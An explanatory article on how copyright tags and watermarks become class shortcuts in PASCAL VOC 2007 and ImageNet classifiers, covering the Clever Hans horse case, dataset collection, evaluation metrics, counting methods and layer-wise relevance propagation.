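# Copyright tags and watermarks as class shortcuts in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet classifiers

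## What a copyright tag can teach a classifier

An image classifier scores a photograph for each class on a fixed list, such as horse, car or sofa. Developers train classifiers on large collections of labelled photographs, mostly from the web, and some of these photographs carry a line of text with the photographer's name or a stock agency's logo. If such a mark appears mainly on pictures of one class, a classifier can label that class correctly by detecting the mark.

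A well-known case concerns horses. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark with twenty classes. On horses the two came out almost level, at 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100, although their averages over all twenty classes were far apart (55.99 and 72.12). The better one overall, a deep neural network, drew its horse score from the horse. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, a design from before deep learning that summarises local image patches by their deviations from a mixture model and scores the summary with a linear classifier. In the example photograph, almost all of its horse score came from the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. (The comparison is not quite like for like: the network's last round of training used the 2012 edition of the benchmark, while the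 Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition.)

A copyright tag, which some papers call a "source tag", is a short line of text, usually at the edge of a photograph, that names the photograph's owner or source. A watermark is text or a logo, often translucent, that lies over the picture. Either one is a class shortcut if it correlates with a class in the dataset without being part of the object and a classifier uses it to predict that class.

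*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its examples include networks that recognise cows by the grass around them and networks that classify objects by texture and ignore shape. The narrower definition excludes texture, which is part of the object, but includes grass. Grass still has a real connection to cows, which tend to stand on it, whereas a copyright tag on a horse photo has nothing to do with the horse.

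### Why an ordinary test does not expose the tag

In supervised classification, people label photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. Each label is one word for the whole picture, so any pattern that tends to occur with the word "horse" can reduce the training error, whether it is a mane, a saddle, a paddock fence or some text in the corner.

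Developers check whether a classifier has merely memorised its training set by scoring it on a test set of labelled photographs kept out of training. They usually create the two sets by dividing a single collection at random. This test can reveal memorisation because the test photographs are new to the classifier, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a tag, because a random split puts tagged photographs in both sets in about the same proportion.

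The organisers of PASCAL VOC 2007 split its 9,963 photographs in half, and Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, describe the class distributions as approximately equal across the two halves. There are 287 horse photographs for training and 274 for testing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, report that about one-fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag. If the tags split as evenly as the classes did, roughly 57 tagged horse photographs went into training and 55 into the test. A classifier that learned from the training set to label tagged photographs as horses would be marked correct on those 55 test photographs.

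Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so testing on more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule a network has learned.

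The same thing happens with photographs and a watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put one translucent watermark on 80% of 4,800 dog photographs and 20% of 4,800 cat photographs. They trained neural networks on these photographs and measured AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.92 on test photographs with the same 80/20 pattern, 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.86 when no photographs had it.

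Clark and colleagues also trained networks on the same kind of photographs without watermarks, and those networks scored 0.85 on the 80/20 test. A developer who chose the highest-scoring networks on that test would therefore have chosen the ones with the shortcut. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists this kind of split, which preserves the same biases in the training and test sets, among the reasons shortcuts go unnoticed.

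### PASCAL VOC 2007 and its scores

The PASCAL VOC 2007 classification task consists of twenty separate yes/no questions, one for each class. For each test photograph and class, the classifier returns its confidence that the photograph contains at least one object of that class. A street scene with a horse and rider may be a "yes" for horse, person and car.

This rules out asking which single class a picture shows. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* also rejects the plain percentage of correct answers, because some classes are far more common than others. Horses appear in 274 of the 4,952 test photographs, so a program that always answers "no horse" is right 94.5% of the time.

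The organisers used precision and recall instead. Both are measured by sorting the test photographs by the classifier's confidence in "horse", from highest to lowest, and choosing a cutoff. Precision is the share of photographs above the cutoff that contain a horse. Recall is the share of all horse photographs that are above the cutoff. If five sorted photographs show a horse, a car, a horse, a dog and a sofa, in that order, a cutoff after the first gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. A cutoff after the third gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1.

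Average precision (AP) turns the whole ranking into one number. The 2007 rules fix eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each level one takes the highest precision that the classifier reaches at that recall or any higher recall, and AP is the mean of the eleven values. In the example, the six levels from 0 to 0.5 get a precision of 1, and the five levels from 0.6 to 1 get 2/3:

AP = (6 × 1 + 5 × 2/3) / 11 ≈ 0.85

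Now suppose the second horse photograph has a copyright tag, and the tag causes the classifier to rank it above the car. AP rises to 1, just as it would if the classifier had become better at recognising horses. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP. The averages of 55.99 and 72.12 in the horse case are mAP scores in percent.

AUROC, the measure in the cat and dog experiment, also depends only on the ranking. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. The five photographs form six pairs of a horse and a non-horse photograph, and the ranking orders five of them correctly, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Counted the same way, a rule based only on the watermark would score 0.80 on Clark and colleagues' 80/20 photographs.

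The PASCAL organisers used AUROC in 2006 but then dropped it, partly because many methods already scored above 95%. When positives are rare, AUROC can be high even if many negatives rank above them. Suppose a classifier for horses ranks 234 photographs without horses first, followed by all 274 photographs with horses. Only 5% of the photographs without horses rank above those with horses, so AUROC is 0.95. But precision never exceeds 274/508, and AP is 0.54.

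### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet-1k is the thousand-class collection used in the yearly ImageNet recognition challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class. Each photograph has one label even when it shows several things, so a picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple.

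Because of that ambiguity, the challenge let a classifier give five classes and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. Watermark studies mostly use the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs whose highest-scoring class matches the label.

The challenge's organisers withheld the test set's labels, and researchers commonly report results on the validation photographs instead. Most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for instance, used the validation set as the test set. The organisers gathered the training and validation photographs by the same method, so a watermark that is common in one class's training photographs is likely to be common in its validation photographs too.

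In PASCAL VOC, a tag can raise the "horse" score on a photograph of a car without changing the car score. ImageNet counts only one predicted class per photograph, so if a watermark makes "carton" the top prediction on a photograph of another class, that photograph is misclassified. Each ImageNet validation photograph accounts for 2 percentage points of its own class's accuracy and 0.002 points of overall accuracy. Even if a class went from 0% to 100%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points.

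### Four things to establish

Text in the corner of a few photographs is not yet a class shortcut. Someone who suspects one has four things to show:

1. The tag is more common in the class than outside it.
2. The model responds to the tag.
3. The response is strong enough to change predictions.
4. The changed predictions affect accuracy.

A count can show whether a tag is unusually common in a class, but only if it covers the other classes too. Suppose the tag is on 55 of the 274 horse photographs in the PASCAL test set and on no others. Then every tagged photograph shows a horse. If the tag were also on 1% of the remaining 4,678 photographs, or 47 pictures, only 54% of tagged photographs would show horses. That is still about ten times the base rate, so the tag would help a classifier, but it would be much weaker evidence. Even a very uneven count shows only that a model could use the tag.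 A model with plenty of other evidence for horses may give the tag hardly any weight.

To study how a model responds to a tag, researchers often begin with a relevance map, an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score for a class, according to some attribution method. If the tag's pixels stand out, the tag may have driven the score. The map alone doesn't establish this, because Clark and colleagues found that watermarks stood out even in maps from networks whose training photographs had no watermarks.

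A classifier can also respond to a tag or watermark without changing its prediction. If a watermark raises an ImageNet photograph's "carton" score from 0.01 to 0.05 while its "crate" score is 0.60, the classifier still predicts "crate". Two tests measure the effect on the prediction directly. A removal test erases the tag from an image that has it, and an insertion test pastes the tag onto an image that lacks it. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran both tests in their 2019 work on the horse case, and pasting the tag onto an image of a car made the Fisher vector classifier predict "horse".

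They called this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not, because it was reacting to tiny, involuntary movements of the questioner's head. Like the checks on a tag, Pfungst's checks involved both removing the cue and adding it. The horse could fail when questioners deliberately held back the movements, and a questioner who made them on purpose could get whatever answer he liked.

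A tag's effect on accuracy has to be measured directly, because it can't be inferred from the number of tagged photographs or a few striking examples. A fifth of the horse photographs may have a tag, but the classifier would rank some of those high from the horse alone, and removing the tag from them would not reduce accuracy. The result also depends on the choice of test photographs. A shortcut usually raises the score on photographs from the original source, and the harm shows up only on photographs where the link between tag and class is different.

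That choice mattered for Clark and colleagues, whose networks lost 0.13 of AUROC when half of each class had the watermark but only 0.06 when no photograph had it. This is probably because AUROC depends only on how the photographs are ranked. When none has the watermark, they all lose the same push towards "dog", so the ranking mostly survives. When half of each class has it, the marked cats move up past unmarked dogs.

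## How tagged photographs enter a class, and how to count them

PASCAL VOC 2007 and ImageNet both began with lists of search terms. Their creators entered the terms into image search sites, downloaded the results, and had people check which pictures showed the right object. Someone who had posted many pictures matching those terms could therefore supply a large part of a class, and any name or logo they had put on their pictures entered the dataset too.

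### PASCAL VOC 2007: keyword searches on Flickr

All the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 come from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* describes how the organisers collected them. They wrote down keywords for each class by free association, so the list for horses included "dressage" and "steeplechase" as well as "horse". A program picked a keyword, retrieved up to 100,000 matches from Flickr, downloaded one of them at random, and repeated this with another keyword until it had about 500,000 photographs. The organisers set no conditions on who had taken a picture or when. They deleted duplicates and near-duplicates, then showed randomly chosen photographs to annotators, who considered 44,269 and kept the 9,963 that make up the dataset.

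The organisers liked Flickr because its users had not taken their pictures for object recognition research. They later found one bias. The collection has an unusual number of Christmas trees because the organisers downloaded the pictures in January 2007 and Flickr listed recent ones first.

A copyright tag can enter a class by the same route. Suppose a photographer uploads hundreds of pictures of riding competitions, all with the same line of text in the corner. A search for horse keywords returns 10,000 photographs, and 500 of them (5%) are this photographer's. Keyword searches return many irrelevant pictures, so perhaps only 20% of the other 9,500 show a horse, while 80% of the competition pictures do. The annotators then keep 1,900 photographs by other people and 400 by the competition photographer, whose share of the horse class is 400 out of 2,300, or 17%. That is more than three times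 the photographer's share of the search results. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Checking that each picture shows the object favours photographers who specialise in it, and they are the people most likely to sign their work.

Neither deleting duplicates nor annotation keeps tagged photographs out of a class. Deleting duplicates removes only copies of the same picture, so 400 different pictures with the same tag would all remain. The annotators' job was to find objects, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that they looked at the horses and ignored the text beside them. They point out that the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade while researchers used the benchmark.

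The last step is to split the photographs into training and test sets, and a random split leaves a common tag in both. Only a very rare tag has much chance of ending up in just one set. With five tagged photographs and an even split, that chance is 1 in 16. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirm that the horse tag is in both sets, on about one-fifth of "the test and training images" of horses.

Splitting by photographer would have put all of one person's pictures in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier that had learned the tag in training would have been tested on images without it.

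### ImageNet: search engines and translated queries

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Russakovsky and colleagues explain in their account of the ImageNet challenge that the makers searched for each class's WordNet synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine typically returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the makers expanded the queries with words from broader categories (for a whippet, "whippet dog") and translated them into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked whether each picture showed the object.

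Search engines cover the whole web, so their results include pictures from shops, picture agencies and manufacturers as well as individuals. If an engine returns only 500 pictures, one large site that ranks well for the query can take up much of the list. Translating the query adds variety, but it also brings in businesses that sell in that language.

A stock agency is one such source. iStockphoto sells licences to use photographs, and it puts its name across the previews so that people can't use them without paying. Search engines index these previews too. This probably affects some classes far more than others. Few people would caption a snapshot of their fruit bowl "Granny Smith", the name of a variety of green apple, but a photographer hoping to sell a picture of an apple has good reason to give the variety.

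Product listings work in much the same way. A cardboard box factory photographs its boxes, prints its name or a salesperson's contact details over the photos, and posts dozens of them. Each one is a good picture of a carton, so the workers who check for cartons will accept it.

For the carton case, it matters that the ImageNet challenge organisers, unlike those of PASCAL VOC, collected the training photographs separately from the validation photographs. They took the training photographs directly from ImageNet, then ran further searches by the same method and divided the new photographs at random between validation and test. A watermark can therefore be common in a class's training photographs and rare in its validation photographs if the later searches happened to reach different websites.

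### What the counts say

About one-fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues got this rounded figure by going through the photographs after a relevance map highlighted the corner of one of them. They don't name the tag's owner, but the tags are similar and sit at the bottom or bottom left of the picture, which suggests a single photographer or archive. The untagged horse photographs are not very varied either, since a large share of them come from show-jumping events and have hurdles in view.

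The most exact count is for ImageNet's Granny Smith class. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) checked the 1,300 training photographs by hand and found watermarks on 90 of them (6.9%). The iStockphoto mark was on 53, which is 4.1% of the class and 59% of its watermarked photographs. The researchers made the count because text kept appearing when they altered pictures to raise a classifier's confidence in the Granny Smith label.

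*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that "many" of the carton training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters at the centre, but does not give a number. It also reports that none of the 50 carton validation photographs have the watermark.

Finding no watermark in 50 carton pictures is limited evidence of how common it was among the pictures the later searches could find. If 10% of those pictures had it, the chance of drawing 50 without one would be about 0.5%, but if 5% had it, the chance would be about 8%. So either the watermark is on a fairly small share of the training photographs too, in which case "many" means dozens rather than hundreds, or the later searches drew on different websites. The second explanation seems more likely given how the organisers collected the two sets, but it is hard to be sure without a count for the training photographs.

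Li and colleagues read the characters in the carton watermarks and found the names of carton factories, or of contact persons at those factories. They conjecture that the watermark goes with cartons on the web itself, and that ImageNet picked up the link from there. The names are good evidence for the first part, since a box factory's name on a picture of a box is hard to explain unless the picture came from the trade. They also found watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, which provides some independent support because LAION is a much larger collection of captioned web pictures that other people assembled in a different way.

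The text can't show how the pictures got from the factories into ImageNet. The obvious possibility is that they may have come from the Chinese translation of the query, since a search in Chinese for cardboard boxes would probably turn up Chinese suppliers. But Chinese factories also sell abroad, so an English query could have found the same pictures. To settle this, one could look up the web addresses of the marked photographs, which ImageNet's makers published, and check what kind of page each one came from and in which language.

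Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) needed clean photographs for an experiment in *Mark My Words* and took a public set of 1,000 ImageNet samples, one from each class. They had to leave out two that already had Chinese watermarks. These two come from different classes, so Chinese watermarks can't be confined to cartons.

The count of 2 in 1,000 gives only a rough estimate of the rate across ImageNet. If the 1,000 are treated as a random sample, the count is compatible with a rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or roughly 300 to 9,000 of the 1.28 million training photographs. It also leaves out every watermark that isn't Chinese, such as iStockphoto's.

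The counts for single classes are also a poor guide to the share of tagged photographs in a typical class. Researchers looked closely at horses, Granny Smiths and cartons because a classifier had behaved oddly on them, so these classes are likely to have more marks than most.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

All the class counts above give the share of a class's photographs that have the tag. The share of tagged photographs that belong to the class measures how well the tag predicts it, and this share also depends on the other classes. For a simple rule such as "call every tagged photograph a horse", the first share is the recall and the second is the precision.

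The iStockphoto mark is on 53 of ImageNet's 1,300 Granny Smith training photographs. The table shows the chance that a marked training photograph is a Granny Smith, for different assumed rates of the mark among the other 1,279,867 training photographs. The last column compares this with the 0.10% chance that a training photograph picked at random is a Granny Smith.

| Assumed rate of the mark in other classes | Marked photographs in other classes | Share of Granny Smiths with the mark | Share of marked photographs that are Granny Smiths | Compared with a random photograph |
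|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.1% | 100% | 986 times as likely |
| 0.01% | 128 | 4.1% | 29% | 289 times |
| 0.1% | 1,280 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 39 times |
| 1% | 12,799 | 4.1% | 0.4% | 4 times |
| 4.1% | 52,179 | 4.1% | 0.1% | no more likely |

The count is 53 in every row, but the mark fully reveals the class in the first row and is useless for identifying it in the last. A watermark on half of a class's photographs would be just as useless if half of all other photographs had it too.

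To see what this does to a prediction, it helps to use odds. Write P(tag | class) for the share of the class's photographs that have the tag, and P(tag | other) for the share among all other photographs. If the tag is unrelated to the rest of the picture once the class is fixed, then

odds with the tag = odds from the rest of the picture × P(tag | class) / P(tag | other)

Suppose the colour and shape of some fruit leave the odds of a Granny Smith at 1 to 10. With the iStockphoto mark on 4.1% of Granny Smith photographs and 0.1% of others, seeing the mark multiplies those odds by 41, to about 4 to 1, and the best guess becomes Granny Smith. If the mark is on 1% of other photographs, it multiplies the odds by only 4.1, to about 2 to 5, and the best guess is still something else. Training doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but a classifier that detects the mark and fits its training labels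 well has to approximate it.

The share of a class's photographs that carry the mark still matters, because it limits how many of them the mark can help classify. Even if the mark never appeared outside the class, it could directly help with only 53 of the 1,300 apple photographs.

A tag can be worth learning even when only a minority of a class's photographs have it, partly because a missing tag is only weak evidence against the class. Suppose the horse tag is on 20% of horse photographs and 1% of the others. The tag's presence multiplies the odds of "horse" by 20, while its absence multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. A classifier can therefore gain a great deal on the tagged fifth of the class and lose very little on the remaining four-fifths.

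### Counting the tag in the other classes

There is less evidence about photographs outside the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags "appear distinctively on horse images", but give no number for photographs without horses. Boreiko and colleagues mention watermarks in several ImageNet classes and add that such a large share of one type of mark "seems to only be present" among the Granny Smiths. Both remarks suggest that the tag predicts its class well, but neither gives a figure, and the second and third rows of the table would fit the remark about the apples about equally well.

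At two seconds per photograph, one person could check the 9,402 PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs without horses for tags in a little over five hours. Checking the ImageNet training photographs at the same rate would take about 711 hours, or eighteen working weeks.

A random sample is quicker but has to be large. Suppose someone checks 3,000 photographs from other classes and finds no iStockphoto mark. This shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate outside the class is below 0.1%, because a count of zero in n photographs puts the upper limit at about 3/n. But at a rate just under 0.1%, only 4% of marked photographs are Granny Smiths (third row of the table), so the sample shows only that this share is between 4% and 100%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 photographs, or about seventeen hours of looking.

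The alternative is a program that detects text or watermarks, though a person must check even a good program's results. If it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked photographs, it will produce about 12,800 false alarms on ImageNet, compared with 53 real marks in the Granny Smith class. Someone can look through that many photographs in about seven hours, so the program still saves most of the work. It will also miss some marks, particularly faint ones. A researcher can estimate how many by running it on a class already counted by hand, such as Granny Smith.

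Much of the text in photographs is on shop signs, packaging and screens, not in copyright tags or watermarks. In some classes the text belongs to the object. Bykov and colleagues name "web site" and "book jacket" as classes with a natural connection to text. A raw count of photographs with text would make those two classes look like the worst cases in ImageNet, although a classifier that recognizes a book jacket by its lettering is using a feature of the object, not a shortcut.

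Anyone counting watermarks also has to decide which ones to treat as the same. The Granny Smith class has 53 photographs with iStockphoto's name and 90 with a watermark of any kind. If a classifier responds only to iStockphoto's design, the right comparison is between those 53 and the photographs in other classes with the same design. If it responds to any pale lettering across a picture, the comparison is between the 90 and all watermarked photographs in other classes, and the precision could be much lower. The problem is greater for the carton class, because different factories print different names. Li and colleagues found that classifiers react to Chinese watermarks whose wording differs from that in the training photographs, so the broader count is probably right for cartons.

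## Tracing a horse prediction back to the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers in 2016 that had almost the same average precision (AP) on horses. The network had a much higher AP on the other five animal classes of PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Class | Fisher vector AP | Network AP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
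| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.18 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.50 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |

(The conference version of the paper gives the Fisher vector classifier's mean over all twenty classes as 55.99, which is a misprint. Lapuschkin and colleagues have 59.99 in the preprint, and the twenty class scores do average to that.)

The Fisher vector classifier did well on horses for no obvious reason, given that it did badly on sheep, cows and dogs. The small gap on horses doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the two classifiers were even closer on sofas, at 0.17 points apart, and the Fisher vector classifier was slightly ahead on chairs. To find out where its horse score came from, the researchers traced it back through the classifier to the pixels.

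### From the photograph to the score

The Fisher vector classifier scales the photograph so that neither side is longer than 480 pixels, converts it to greyscale, and covers it with overlapping patches 16 to 40 pixels wide. A typical photograph yields about 69,000 patches.

The classifier computes a SIFT descriptor for each patch by dividing it into a 4 × 4 grid and recording how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in every cell. A compression step then reduces the resulting 128 numbers to 80. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, observe that a classifier built on SIFT responds to hard edges by design, and printed letters consist almost entirely of hard edges.

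The next step uses a vocabulary of typical patches, which developers prepare in advance by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the descriptors of all the training photographs. The model represents the descriptors as 256 overlapping clusters, each with a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight p, which is the share of descriptors it accounts for. The fit does not use class labels, so a cluster might collect patches of grass, sharp vertical edges or anything else common in the photographs.

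The classifier then measures how each patch of a new photograph deviates from these clusters. Let l be the patch's descriptor and g the degree to which the patch belongs to a given cluster (over all clusters, these degrees add up to 1). For that cluster, the patch produces three kinds of entry:

membership = (g − p) / √p

deviation from the mean = (g / √p) × (l − μ) / σ

deviation from the spread = (g / √(2p)) × ((l − μ)² / σ² − 1)

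Each cluster has one number for membership and 80 for each of the two kinds of deviation, one for every number in the descriptor. That makes 161 entries per cluster and about 41,000 for all 256 clusters.

Dividing by √p gives rare kinds of patch more weight. Suppose a patch belongs half to a cluster (g = 0.5) and lies two standard deviations above the cluster's mean in one of the 80 numbers. If the cluster accounts for 4% of all descriptors, the weighted deviation is 0.5 / 0.2 × 2 = 5. If it accounts for only 1%, the weighted deviation is 0.5 / 0.1 × 2 = 10. Small lettering is uncommon in photographs, so its patches may well fall into rare clusters.

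The classifier averages the entries over all the patches to get one long list of numbers for the photograph, called the Fisher vector. Averaging discards the position of each patch. To keep some of the layout, the classifier computes eight Fisher vectors, one for the whole picture, three for its thirds and four for its quarters, and joins them into a list of about 330,000 entries.

This layout helps the classifier pick up a tag, because the bottom-left quarter has entries of its own. A line of text that covers 1% of the picture and lies entirely in that quarter covers 4% of the quarter, so it changes the quarter's average about four times as much as it changes the whole picture's.

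The classifier then normalises the list by replacing each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign, and scaling the result to length 1. The square root increases small entries relative to large ones. For example, 0.25 is 25 times 0.01, but its square root is only five times that of 0.01. A small piece of text can therefore have more influence than its area would suggest.

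Finally, a linear classifier multiplies each normalised entry x(d) by a weight w(d), sums the products and adds a constant b:

score = b + Σ w(d) × x(d)

Training sets the weights separately for each of the twenty classes. If certain entries from the bottom-left quarter correlate with the label "horse" in the training photographs, training can give them large weights in the horse score.

### From the score back to the pixels

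Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes through the same steps in reverse. It divides the score among the inputs of the last step, then divides each of those shares, called relevances, among the inputs of the step before, and so on until every pixel has one. Ideally the total relevance stays the same at every step, a property called conservation, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. A pixel counted towards "horse" if its relevance is positive and against it if negative.

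To see how one division works, suppose that a quantity j is the sum z(j) of contributions z(i, j) from several inputs i. The simplest rule gives input i the fraction z(i, j) / z(j) of j's relevance. This goes wrong when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because z(j) is then close to zero and the fractions become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a constant ε:

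R(i) = Σ over j of [ z(i, j) / (z(j) + ε × sign(z(j))) ] × R(j)

Here R stands for relevance, and the sum covers every quantity j to which input i contributes.

For example, patches on a tag, the horse's mane and the grass might all contribute to one Fisher vector entry with a relevance of 0.6. The table shows their shares of the 0.6 with and without ε, for two different contributions from the grass.

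| | Tag | Mane | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributions, case A** | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| Relevance with ε = 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Relevance with ε = 1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.51 |
| **Contributions, case B** | 5 | 3 | −7.9 | 0.1 |
| Relevance with ε = 0 | 30 | 18 | −47.4 | 0.60 |
| Relevance with ε = 1 | 2.73 | 1.64 | −4.31 | 0.05 |

In case A, the constant ε makes little difference. In case B, the simple rule gives the tag a relevance of 30, fifty times the 0.6 being divided, and this one entry could be far larger than the rest of the map. Setting ε to 1 reduces the tag's share to 2.73, but most of the 0.6 is lost, so conservation no longer holds.

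Researchers had already used LRP on neural networks and on an older kind of patch-based classifier, where they could assume that most contributions were positive. Fisher vector entries are deviations and have both signs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues adopted the epsilon rule for them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Each entry of the normalised Fisher vector receives w(d) × x(d), plus an equal share of the constant b. These amounts add up exactly to the score. The procedure treats the two normalisation steps as part of the linear classifier, so they need no division of their own.
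2. The epsilon rule divides each entry's relevance among the patches, in proportion to what each patch contributed to that entry. A patch's relevance is its total over all entries.
3. Each patch's relevance spreads evenly over the pixels it covers. A pixel's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the patches that include it.

The division among patches uses ε = 100. This has less effect than its size suggests, because each denominator is a sum over tens of thousands of patches. It probably matters most in entries where the contributions nearly cancel.

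Step 3 spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps coarse. A SIFT descriptor summarises its patch without keeping the individual pixels, so there is no exact way to divide the relevance among them. A map can highlight the corner of a photograph but not the letters in that corner. Bach and colleagues later sharpened the maps by computing a separate relevance for each of the sixteen cells in a patch's grid.

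For the neural network, the researchers used a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides twice the relevance of j among the inputs with positive contributions, and takes the same amount as j's relevance away from those with negative ones:

R(i) = Σ over j of [ 2 × z⁺(i, j) / z⁺(j) − z⁻(i, j) / z⁻(j) ] × R(j)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contributions, and z⁺(j) and z⁻(j) are their totals. Because 2 − 1 = 1, the total stays the same. A network has an explicit connection from every pixel to the units above it, which allows much finer maps. Some of the difference between the two classifiers' maps therefore comes from the method, but different rules could hardly move the relevance from a horse to the corner of the picture.

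### Testing the maps by replacing patches

If a relevance map is right, destroying the parts of a photograph it marks as most relevant should lower the classifier's score faster than destroying random parts. The researchers tested this for the Fisher vector classifier on photographs in which it had correctly detected the object, covering all twenty classes.

They ranked each photograph's patches by relevance, then replaced the descriptors in that order with random ones drawn from the mixture model. This avoided painting over pixels, which could itself push the score towards some class, because random colours create new edges and a blurred area can look like sky or water. They replaced 10,000 descriptors per photograph, about one in seven, and recorded the score after every hundred.

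Replacing patches in the order of their LRP ranking lowered the score more steeply than replacing them in random order. Of the LRP variants tested, the epsilon rule with ε = 100 gave the best ranking, even though it does not conserve relevance.

A random order is a weak baseline. The result is also an average over many kinds of photograph, so it gives some reason to trust the maps in general but does not test the horse tag specifically.

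### What the horse maps showed

In the example photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on the copyright tag, and the network's was on the horse and rider. To see whether this was typical, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the relevance maps of 47 to 177 randomly sampled photographs for each class and classifier. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's average map was again strong in the bottom-left corner, while the network's was strongest around the middle of the picture, where the horses usually are.

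An average map detects this tag well because the tag stays in roughly the same place while horses vary in position and size. It would be much worse at detecting a watermark whose position varied between images. It also doesn't show how many predictions depend on the tag, because a strong response in the tagged fifth of the horse photographs could be enough to make the corner stand out.

The researchers also measured how much a classifier used the background. PASCAL VOC has a hand-drawn box around each object, so they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the highest ratio was 1.08, for boats, where most of the relevance lay on the water. When they gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, the evidence counted strongly against "boat" and the classifier predicted "aeroplane".

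The ratio for horses was 0.40, slightly below the classifier's average of 0.43 over the twenty classes, and seven classes had higher ratios. The network's ratio for horses was 0.28. This measure alone would not have drawn attention to the horse class, probably because a tag covers very few pixels and most horse photographs don't have one, so its relevance adds little to the average over all the background.

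In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the maps into groups and found that some of the classifier's horse predictions relied mainly on show-jumping hurdles. The tag therefore can't explain all of the classifier's good score on horses.

### Erasing the tag and pasting it onto a car

In a Fisher vector classifier, a tag's relevance can differ considerably from the amount by which the score would fall without the tag. This is because removing the tag changes the normalisation, which rescales every other entry in the vector.

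When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag in 2016, the Fisher vector classifier's map changed completely, while the network's stayed much the same. Their 2019 paper reports that without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output was virtually unchanged. The Fisher vector classifier also stopped detecting the horse in a second photograph after they edited out the tag.

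Erasing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from detecting a horse, but the retouching itself may have disturbed the classifier. The insertion test helps to address this doubt. Lapuschkin and colleagues made a composite picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they pasted in the tag from the horse photographs, the classifier detected a horse. It is hard to explain both results by damage from editing.

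The test shows only that the tag was enough to produce a false "horse" prediction, because the classifier scores each class separately. The paper's main text goes further, describing the result as a change from "car" to "horse".

Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow in the background may already have brought the horse score close to the threshold, making it easier for the tag to change the prediction. The tag clearly made the difference in this picture, but it might not be enough on a photograph of a car in a city street. Pasting it onto a few hundred photographs without horses would show how often it produces a horse prediction.

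Some evidence comes from a larger set of photographs. In their 2019 work, the researchers divided the test set's horse photographs into those with and without the tag, and compared the share that each classifier detected. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the share the network detected.

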